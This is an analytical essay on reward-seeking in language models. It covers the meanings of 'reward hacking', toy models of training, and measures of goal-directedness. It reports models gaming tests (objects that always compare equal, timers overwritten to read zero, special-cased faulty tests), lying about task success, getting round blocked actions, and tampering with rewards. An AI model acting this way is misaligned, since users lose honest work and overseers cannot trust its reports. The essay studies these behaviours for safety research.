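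When a LessWrong reader asked which algorithms actually optimize reward, the answers also depended on how a system chooses its actions. One answer gave the simple example of best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest, so the score directly determines the choice. Suppose 1 in 100 of the language model's programs is useless but gets the top score because the reward model is faulty, and no other program scores as high. The system will return one of these useless programs 1% of the time with n = 1 and about 63% of the time with n = 100, even if the language model itself does not have high scores as a goal.

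Someone who had worked on the neuroscience of reward and decisions argued that any system will optimize reward if it chooses actions by accurately predicting their total reward. On this view, people do this badly because they imagine only a few vivid outcomes and roughly average them. The writer expected smarter systems to do it better. Another commenter doubted this, since very intelligent people often refuse to trade what they care about for pleasure.

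Gwern and Turner therefore disagree about more than words, at least for systems that plan. But most language models today are trained with policy gradients and have no built-in search over rewards. For these models, the practical question is whether training leads them to reason about reward and act on that reasoning.

### When would training produce a reward-seeker?

*Physics of RL*, a March 2026 essay, tries to answer this question with a toy model. It defines a reward-seeker as an AI that, in many environments, habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts accordingly, whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means. This excludes an AI that chooses actions it believes will be rewarded but doesn't reason about wanting reward, as might happen. The essay examines when to expect this reasoning, which the author and colleagues had seen emerge in real training.

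The toy model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two classes, reward-seeking or not. In each environment, meaning each kind of training task,

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and l is the average reward of the others. The essay calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. Training favours reward-seeking while s is greater than l. But both skills improve with practice, and both can eventually reach a perfect score.

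If p starts at 1%, the local skill gets 99 times as many attempts to learn from, so it may catch up with the reward-seeking skill before reward-seeking becomes common. Once it catches up, training no longer favours reward-seeking. In a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail if it starts with a large enough advantage, or if its skill improves quickly enough with practice to overtake the local skill.

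Training in more environments can change the outcome. The essay assumes that what a model learns in one environment partly transfers to others. Working out what a grader rewards may help on many tasks, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only on that kind. If so, each new environment helps the model learn reward-seeking faster in all of them but does little for skills that are useful in only one, and with enough environments reward-seeking outcompetes those skills.

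The critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which this happens. It is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. On a plot of one against the other with logarithmic scales on both axes, the boundary was nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor. For example, if a probability 100 times smaller required 10 times as many environments, one 10,000 times smaller would require about 100 times as many.

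The author then let the environments differ in how easy they were to learn, how the model started out on them and how similar they were to one another. The slope of the line stayed nearly the same across several ways of arranging the environments. The number of environments at any point on the line means little, because the author adjusted the distances between environments to make the versions comparable.

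All of this depends on reward-seeking having an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as the local skills. One commenter thought that drives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies there easier to find and learn. Another noted that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If such general skills help a model do its tasks properly, more varied training might favour them over reward-seeking.

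The essay lists further simplifications. Its equations assume that getting better at the task without thinking about reward does not improve the reward-seeking skill. The author considers this unrealistic and thinks it makes reward-seeking harder to reach. The equations also assume that every attempt falls into one of the two classes and that effects from different environments add up. They change probabilities smoothly, so reward-seeking can grow from a tiny start. The experiments with keys and hammers suggest that in a real run a very rare pattern may shrink instead, because the model hardly ever tries it. The straight line might therefore not hold where reward-seeking starts out rarest.

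Toy models like these can show that a claim is not true in general. They count against the ideas that training always finds the highest-scoring policy and that a model which rarely thinks about reward will never come to think about it often. They can't show how likely a large model is to become a reward-seeker, because nobody knows the starting probability, the difference in skill or the amount of transfer in a large training run. Geodesic likewise says that its models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models.

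*Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in smaller experiments. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model so that it sometimes reasons about reward, and choose environments in which this helps. They would then train copies on one environment at a time and check whether reward-seeking spreads faster when its advantage is larger, and whether it transfers to other environments better than local skills do. Finally, they would train copies on many environments at once. If the toy model is right, these copies should become reward-seekers from a lower starting probability than the copies trained on one environment.

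## Do people who argue about "reward hacking" mean the same thing?

Models already "reward hack" in large numbers, so the experiments that *Physics of RL* proposes may seem unnecessary. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a LessWrong post that draws on more than three thousand examples, argues that training has taught models to expect more reward, on the whole, for finishing a task than for respecting safeguards and leaving it undone, so they break the safeguards "in pursuit of the reward". People often go further and conclude that reward must be what models are after, which would make Turner wrong. Whether this follows depends on what "reward hacking" means.

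### From the cleaning robot to the coding agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "reward hacking" for cases where an objective function has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Most of the paper's examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The paper also mentions a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design a circuit that keeps time and instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC.

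"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also applied the term "reward hacking" to an agent that interferes with the scoring itself, such as a board-game player that tampers with the sensor that counts its points. The paper's term for this kind of reward tampering is wireheading. So from early on, "reward hacking" covered both unintended solutions and attacks on the reward mechanism.

Amodei and colleagues sorted these cases by what had gone wrong with the reward function or its implementation, such as an imperfect sensor or a feedback loop, and not by what the agent wanted. A robot that closes its eyes might be seeking a high score, or it might just have learned to close its eyes. But they sometimes wrote as if the motive were clear, for instance when they said that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

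In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues preferred the term in their title, which they defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compared it to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good mark. The comparison fits the behaviour, but the student wants the mark, and a reader can easily attribute the same motive to the AI system without noticing.

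In the classic examples of reward hacking, the score that the behaviour earned was also used to train the system. That isn't true of many cases that people now call reward hacking. For example, after a coding agent's training has ended, a user gives it a task in plain words and it rigs the tests. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes another change, from older systems that usually stumbled on their hacks to recent models that often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat on purpose.

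Some writers use the term even more broadly. Rogero's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), applies it to cyberattacks that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026, apparently to cheat on tests. The report also applies it to an image classifier that was trained without reinforcement learning and learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognizing which hospital had taken the scan. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term for best-of-n sampling with a faulty reward model. As the number of responses to choose from grows, the quality of the chosen one can rise and then fall, because the system increasingly picks responses that the reward model overrates. The language model hasn't been trained on the faulty scores and need not be cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term more narrowly,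 keeping "reward hacking" for training and saying that models "cheat" on evaluations.

### Two phenomena with one name

In March 2026, the essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguished two meanings that cover most of these uses. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well although the developers did not want it to. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt, whatever the cause.

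A model exploits its reward function if it gets high reward under the function used to train it but not under the one its developers would have preferred. Nobody can diagnose this from a transcript alone, because a model with a different training history could have produced the same transcript. Task gaming, by contrast, is visible in the transcript to anyone who knows what the user wanted.

Exploitation can happen without task gaming. Rogero describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, which happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often, and OpenAI then used some of those outputs to train further models, which became fixated on goblins. This was a nuisance, but the models were not cheating on anything users had asked for.

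Researchers can rarely measure R′ for a chatbot, but they can on artificial tasks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes models that explain a decision by citing the features that determine it. Training on an exact reward raised their average true score on new problems from 0.731 to 0.871. Other runs used a faulty check that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Late in training, one model cited eight features when three would have been enough. Adding features can never make an explanation fail this check, so the model had learned to pad its explanations.

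The two phenomena can also occur together. A program's tests usually compare the object it returns with the correct answer. A model can write a program that returns an object whose comparison method always reports a match, so every test passes. If it does this during training and passing earns reward, the model has cheated on the task in its prompt and training has reinforced the cheating. Anthropic described this trick in a study of how such training affects a model.

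### Cheating after honest training

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a study that Turner mentored, tested the common assumption that a model cheats on a user's task only if a faulty reward reinforced similar cheating in training. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests, even by special-casing, or it would get no reward. With this prompt, the model special-cased 28% of the time.

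The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model to pick out the honest ones. They then checked its verdicts by hand and removed two or three cheats it had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned two copies of the original model on these examples, one with the same system prompt, which encouraged cheating, and one with that encouragement removed. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than the original model. The second cheated significantly more than the original, even though every program it had trained on was honest.

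The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the programs. In half of the reasoning passages the model mentioned test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it pointed out that one was wrong. A model would naturally think this way after reading an instruction to pass the tests at any cost. Because the researchers removed the instruction, the second copy learned to think this way unprompted, and a model that thinks more about passing tests will sometimes cheat to pass them.

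GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, instead cheated less after training on the same examples, even without the encouragement in the prompt. Presumably they already thought about the tests, so the honest endings affected them more than the suspicious reasoning did. But for every model in the study, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping it.

The researchers say this is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat today. They found the effect in one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate chosen answers and has no reward function. Still, the result refutes the claim that cheating requires training on cheats. One could defend the claim by calling the training signal faulty because it approved suspicious reasoning along with honest programs. But if any training that leads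 to cheating counts as faulty, the claim is true by definition and no longer helps developers find the cause.

Models that have opportunities to cheat in training don't always learn to cheat, either. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting reinforcement learning to produce hacking. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another.

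### How often models cheat on tasks

The broadest published comparison is *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026). The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a customer service model has to send each customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it leaves the link out more often for angry customers. In another, the model has to summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and a program checks only the format and length of each summary.

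Every frontier model tested cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 cheated least. In each of four pairs of open models, the model cheated more often after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks than before it. The increases ranged from 32% to 170% of the earlier rate. With a 170% increase, a model that had cheated in 10% of cases would now cheat in 27%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others.

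Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also say they can't tell how much of the cheating comes from exploits that training reinforced and how much from general styles of reasoning that it taught. They measured task gaming, but its connection to misspecified-reward exploitation remains a hypothesis.

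Newer models still cheat, sometimes very often. Rogero collects several figures from 2026. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. In these tasks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, a model must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard coding benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer. The research group Transluce judged that nearly 2% of transcripts of real coding sessions contained severe misconduct, such as a flagrant lie about whether the task had succeeded.

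These numbers measure different things. The first counts attempts, the second counts successful solutions, and the third covers ordinary work in which most tasks offer less to gain from cheating. Results also differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another benchmark showed the same pattern except for Claude models, and a third showed that more capable models cheat less.

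### "Models reward hack, so reward is their target"

Without the contested words, this argument becomes several arguments. If "reward hack" means misspecified-reward exploitation, the argument is that training reinforced behaviour the developers did not want, so the model chooses its actions in order to raise its training score. The one-parameter policy is a counterexample here too. If its developers had wanted B and rewarded A by mistake, it would be exploiting a misspecified reward, but it still could not be choosing A in order to raise its score.

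If "reward hack" means task gaming, a model that passes the tests without doing what the user wanted has reward hacked, but this doesn't show that it chooses its actions to raise its training score. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini passed faulty tests after training only on honest programs, and a model working for a user normally has no training score to raise.

Of the behaviors called "reward hacking", reward tampering is the strongest evidence that a model was after reward. If a model overwrites its own reward function to return the highest possible number, this usually does little except raise the number, so the number is a good guess at what the model was after. Because the term also covers behavior such as rigging unit tests, it is easy to draw the same conclusion from that weaker evidence.

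The prediction test gives a more favorable result. We can add a third hypothesis to the task and grader hypotheses from the faulty test suite example, that training gave the model a habit of hard-coding answers when honest attempts fail, without considering who is scoring. Suppose the model cheats on a given task with probability 5% under the task hypothesis and 80% under each of the others. Someone who starts with 80% on the task hypothesis and 10% on each of the others, and then sees the model cheat once, will move to 20% on the task hypothesis and 40% on each of the others.

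The cheat is evidence that the model follows its grader, since it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 10% to 40%. But it is equally strong evidence for the habit. More cheats of the same kind would nearly rule out the task hypothesis and leave the other two equally likely. To tell those two apart, researchers need a situation in which a habit and a belief about the grader lead to different actions.

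Turner replied to the argument in December 2025, because people kept asking him about it. He divided the old meaning of "reward hacking" into specification gaming, where a system finds unintended ways to produce outputs that score well, and reward optimization, where it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks nearly everything people have observed is specification gaming, whereas his 2022 essay was about reward optimization. He blames the word "reward" for the confusion. He thinks that if everyone had said models game specifications a lot, few people would have seen this as a problem for his essay. He had made the same mistake himself, and had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered what they were about.

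Turner is right that this argument depends heavily on the word, but his own definitions have shifted too. A model that reliably hard-codes answers in training, when an honest program would fail the tests, seems to count as a reward optimizer under his 2022 definition. The criteria he published in December 2025 exclude it, because they also require the model to try to influence the reward signal itself. Widespread cheating on tests therefore doesn't contradict his later prediction, but it may bear on the earlier one.

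### What people mean by "wants reward"

Some researchers who say that models want reward don't mean what Turner denies. One LessWrong commenter often says that reinforcement learning makes an AI "want to get reward", meaning that the AI does things that would score higher on the untampered reward function. The commenter doubts that an AI would care about the literal number and asks why the difference matters when a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite.

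This commenter and Turner could agree on most points, since both expect models to game tests and neither expects them to tamper with the stored reward number. Their dispute is largely about words. Another participant in the same discussion found it plausible that an AI would care about the literal reward, and compared this to people who take addictive drugs. This participant and Turner expect different behaviour from a model that discovers how to change its own score.

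The difference can matter in practice even if it rarely shows. A company that expected its model to pursue the stored number would work harder to secure the computers that calculate reward. And if future models keep learning while they work for users, they will have a reward signal then too.

The line between gaming a test and tampering with a reward is not always clear. A commenter described a model that was told to make a program run as fast as possible and instead overwrote the timer to report zero seconds. This looks like tampering, since the model altered the measuring device. It also looks like specification gaming, since the instructions amounted to making a number small. The commenter suspected the distinction might not be a natural one.

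Steve Byrnes suggested avoiding the term altogether. He would draw the chain of causes that leads from an AI's action to its reward signal, and ask where on that chain the AI intervenes. For the cases above, the chain could look like this:

| Link in the chain | Intervention at this link |
|---|---|
| Events in the task itself | A boat in a racing game circles to collect power-ups and never finishes the race |
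| What a sensor, camera or timer records | The cleaning robot closes its eyes; the model makes the timer report zero |
| The rule that turns the record into a score | A model rewrites its reward function to return the highest possible number |
| The stored score | A model overwrites the number in the computer's memory |

Byrnes counts the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, so he would place that case at the second link. He accepts that some cases are borderline. If a model edits a test file, for example, one could say it has changed either the record or the rule. But two people who agree on which file the model edited and what happened next can disagree only about how to label the links.

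In his view, when people call an AI's behaviour reward hacking, the AI has nearly always intervened early in the chain, but they talk as if it had intervened, or meant to intervene, at the end. The chain separates where the AI intervened from what it was aiming at. We can tell from a log that the model changed the timer, but not whether it was aiming at a low reading, a high score or a large number in memory. When a coding agent deletes a failing test for an ordinary user, the later links are missing because nobody calculates a reward.

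### Remedies and names

The choice of words matters in practice because the two phenomena call for different remedies. If training has been rewarding hard-coded answers, the obvious step is to fix the tests. Rogero reports broad agreement that this reduces cheating, though models often try another way to cheat. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, agents tried to get round the block with other commands.

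If a model cheats for some other reason, better tests in training may not help much. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests making models less determined to appear successful and more willing to admit defeat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried something similar by changing the prompt. When they told models to skip any article they could not summarize, cheating fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. Giving models a similar option worked less well in the coding settings. Telling models not to use a particular exploit also reduced cheating for nearly all of them, but this requires knowing the exploit in advance.

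The remedies don't divide perfectly between the two. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the method that made GPT-4o-mini cheat. Developers generate answers with a prompt that discourages cheating, then train the model as if the prompt had allowed it. This kept models from learning to overwrite their evaluation functions and to special-case faulty tests, even though the reward was still faulty.

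*Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a misspecified reward and calling the other phenomenon "task gaming". This helps mainly because "task gaming" does not suggest a cause. Someone who hears that a model reward hacks is likely to look for a faulty reward, and may stop looking once they find one.

The narrower term would be hard to apply, because most people can't see how a commercial model was trained and so could seldom say whether it reward hacks. A commenter who discussed this with Byrnes also found it strange that the word would depend on the training history. The commenter imagined building a test environment for a friend, in which a model gets a high score by doing something the builder did not want. The builder would have to ask whether the friend had used the score for training before knowing what to call the behaviour.

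The alternative terms also have problems. "Specification gaming" fits badly when a model breaks an explicit instruction. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, both with and without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt. Byrnes asks how a model can be gaming its specification when it does the opposite of what the specification says. "Cheating" covers such cases and needs no explanation, but it suggests intent, which is often what people disagree about.

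Even the two new terms would cover nearly the same behavior if a model did pursue reward. Such a model would treat a high training score as its task, so it would be gaming that task whenever it exploited a faulty reward. The essay argues for keeping the terms apart for this reason, since merging them now would assume that models seek reward.

That argument is persuasive for research papers, where a wrong guess about the cause can lead people to choose the wrong remedy. It is less persuasive for everyday use, because ten years of papers use the old term in the old ways, and a reader who searches for "task gaming" will miss nearly all of them. Whichever term they use, writers can avoid most of the confusion by stating which score the model raised and whether anyone trained it on that score. For most commercial models, outsiders can find out which score the model raised, but only the company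 knows whether it was trained on that score.

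## Is having a goal a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Asking whether a model pursues reward assumes that it pursues some goal. A simple mathematical result shows that whatever a system does, it maximizes some utility function. The assumption is therefore true of every system, which makes it of little use.

### Everything maximizes something

A device that always outputs 0 maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to each step with an output of 0 and nothing to any other step. We can do the same for a falling stone or a person by choosing a function that gives 1 to whatever they actually do and 0 to everything else.

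A description that would fit any behaviour can't be used to predict what a system will do. After the device has output 0 three times, its behaviour has maximized the function above, but it has also maximized a function that assigns a value of 1 to outputting 0 on each of the first three steps and to outputting 1 on every later step. The two functions predict different outputs on the fourth step.

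We get predictions only when we restrict what the utility function can depend on. If utility can depend on the output but not on the step number, the device must output 0 again, unless 0 and 1 have equal utility. Or suppose the output controls a heater, and utility can depend only on the room's temperature. A device that heats a cold room on Mondays but leaves the same room cold on Tuesdays can't be maximizing any such function, unless both temperatures have equal utility.

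Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this result against a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. The argument starts from coherence theorems. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea can end up with the same tea and three pennies fewer. A very intelligent system would avoid such losses, the argument goes, so it will act as if it maximizes expected utility and will therefore pursue goals.

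Shah denied the last step. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez discusses Shah's example of a robot that only twitches. The robot maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever its twitches actually cause and 0 to anything else. Yet it has no tendency to protect itself, whereas a robot trying to twitch for as long as possible might.

Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem states that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is never better than some available alternative and sometimes worse. This objection matters only if we restrict the utility function. Without a restriction, every agent counts as a maximizer, so such a theorem would apply to no agents.

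Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the coherence argument against Shah, but their later discussion showed that they had different steps of it in mind. Grace meant that a system with weak or conflicting aims has a reason to make them consistent, and so tends to become more goal-directed. Shah found this reasonable, and had meant only that intelligence by itself doesn't give a system any aims to start with. That part of their dispute was about words. How strong the force toward goal-directedness is remains an open factual question, and neither of them claimed to know the answer.

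Shah also thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, for reasons that don't depend on the theorems. For example, developers often train systems based on the systems' results, and a system that wanders in circles achieves little. This is a claim about how training works, so evidence can count for or against it.

### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires only when this helps us predict what it will do, and much later work builds on this suggestion. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

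*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves that path to be explained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well.

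Fernandez's reply to Shah uses a similar idea. A program could predict the twitching robot by just printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the whole world and find the behaviour with the highest utility, but it would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer.

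Shah answered that such definitions may describe our ignorance rather than the system. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to defining goals by whatever model is best for a particular person, but a weaker one to defining them by the shortest program, which doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about laptops. The shortest program's length does depend on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed amount.

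Another commenter had the more practical worry that we might have to work out much of an AI's behaviour to find out whether the shortest program treats it as a maximizer, and that by then we could check directly whether the AI deceives people.

### Two ways to measure it

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's choice of stance into a calculation. In their experiments, a marker moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. If it is a device, it reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. If it is an agent, it heads for a balloon by the shortest route, with some rate of error. For an observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely,

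P(agent | moves) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the agents that the observer considers, and M_device is the average over all the devices.

When the marker ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. It favoured an agent by about 940 to one when the marker went straight to a balloon. A clumsy 66-step route to a balloon only 36 steps away favoured an agent even more strongly, by about 98,000 to one. That balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been very unlikely to get there by simple reactions.

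The result can depend heavily on whether the observer lets agents change goals and which goals the observer considers. In one run the marker headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. This track overwhelmingly favours the agent description if agents can change goals midway, and the device description if they can't. If the list of possible goals had included running in circles, the agent description could have predicted the circular track well too.

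MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. For a single choice among n actions, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

Here p_β(a | s) is the probability that a Boltzmann agent with the proposed utility function would choose action a in situation s. A larger β means this imaginary agent chooses the better action more reliably. E averages over what the real system does. The formula uses the β that predicts the system best and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess from the accuracy of those predictions.

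In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess would get log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because MEG measures how well the cheese's location predicts the mouse's movements, whether towards the cheese or away from it.

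The device that always outputs 0 shows why the choice of target matters. If the utility function can depend on the output itself, the device scores the full 0.69, which is the trivial result again. It scores 0 if utility can depend only on something the output doesn't affect, such as tomorrow's weather. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a system's own actions out of the target. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

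They also tested MEG on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the score for the agent's true reward function fell, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of aiming for it. But when the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it were aiming at those squares alone.

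### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticize both behavioural measures, such as MEG, and mechanistic measures, which look for goals inside a system. Their example of a mechanistic measure comes from Xu and Rivera (2024), who trained classifiers on networks' activations (the values a network computes as it runs) to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback from those trained with dense feedback. This approach relies on the theory that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness.

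Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's arguments fail. In one, they remove the cheese from the grid, so that wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They say it follows that every agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence. But if the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, every value of β gives left and right the same probability, and MEG is 0. MacDermott and colleagues proved this in general. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof in a footnote, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. They are equal only because none of them gives any evidence of a goal.

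Another argument is that measuring goals becomes intractable when agents respond to each other. If two mice are racing for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, so the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for using these measures on AI systems that work together. But even if a quantity is too hard to calculate, its value may not depend on who is calculating it.

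Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment supports this only weakly, because these classifiers used raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations. It might have been easy to tell the networks apart by running them on data from both tasks.

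Their best argument concerns how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Researchers can settle many of these questions by offering the mouse different things. But they can always think of finer distinctions, and after any finite set of experiments some descriptions will fit the results equally well, much as some reward functions fit behaviour in a fixed environment equally well. We therefore shouldn't expect to find a single correct description of what the mouse wants. Some descriptions are still better than others. "It wants cheese", for example, predicts the mouse's behaviour far better than "it wants to go left".

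A measurement can be objective in two senses, labelled here with Chalmers's subscripts. It is objective₁ if it doesn't depend on any choice of framework, and objective₂ if everyone who makes the same choices gets the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness is objective₁, because a score measures only how well a system fits a certain model. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it is, and they write that MEG depends heavily on which variables we choose. Their mouse's score is still objective₂, since anyone who chooses the same variables gets 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions. The two groups disagree about what to study next, since Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch goal-directed behaviour emerge in simulations of many agents.

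### What remains without the word "goal"

Researchers also disagree about whether thermostats are agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that some definitions count thermostats as agents, while other writers insist that thermostats only behave as if they were. Both sides agree about the sensor, the switch and the heater, so this looks like a dispute about a word. But if the sceptics mean that a thermostat feels no desire for warmth, the dispute is about consciousness, which Chalmers thinks is bedrock.

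*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the intentional stance as optional, and holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent. It doubts that methods like Orseau and colleagues' can, in principle, separate agents from non-agents. But even if everyone stopped using the words "agent", "goal", "want", "aim" and "objective", at least two questions about the system would remain.

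One factual question is how well a short description of a system predicts what it will do in new situations. In most rooms, "it keeps the room near 70°F" and "it turns the heater on when the sensor reads below 70" predict the same behaviour from a thermostat. But if there is a hot lamp next to the sensor in a freezing room, the heater stays off, as the second description predicts, and the room stays cold. A person who wanted a warm room would move the lamp. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes like this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour well only in familiar conditions.

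The other question is whether changing some internal state would change the system's behaviour across many situations. A thermostat has such a state, since turning the dial from 70 to 60 changes when the heater comes on in any room. AlphaGo's network may not have one. "It wants to win" predicts its moves in many positions it has never encountered, but its weights need not contain anything like a dial that would make it play to lose. So a thermostat can do well on the internal question and badly on the predictive one, while AlphaGo may do the reverse. "Does it have a goal?" combines the two questions, which is one reason people answer it differently for the same system.

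Shah has proposed that definitions of "objective" used in arguments about AI risk should be probable and predictive. A definition is probable if there is good reason to think that the AI systems people build will have objectives in that sense. It is predictive if knowing that a system has such an objective tells us something important about how it will act in new situations. "It maximizes some utility function" is certain to be true but predicts nothing. "It compares possible plans and carries out whichever scores highest on a fixed internal scale" would predict a lot, but it is much less certain that a language model works this way. An argument is invalid if it uses the first definition to show that AI will have objectives and the second to show that those objectives are dangerous.

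### Does the character have the goals, or something behind it?

With a language model, it isn't clear which system we are describing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, such as real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of these, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with this character. They think it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but that it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a story.

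Without using the word "goal", we can still ask whether a short description explains the Assistant's behaviour and whether internal states help produce it. The evidence for both is fairly good. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code that nobody had asked for led it to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model did not become broadly misaligned. A short description explains both results: training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Researchers also found a feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Misaligned behaviour became more common when they strengthened this feature and less common when they weakened it.

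This doesn't show that the Assistant is the only thing in the model with goals. Marks and colleagues describe several views of what else there might be:

| View | What exists besides the Assistant | What it leads one to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals of its own | The Assistant's traits explain everything goal-directed that the model does |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character to play | Each passage fits some character, but the choice of character serves an end that training rewarded |
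| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant | The Assistant sometimes acts in ways that serve the actor's goals |
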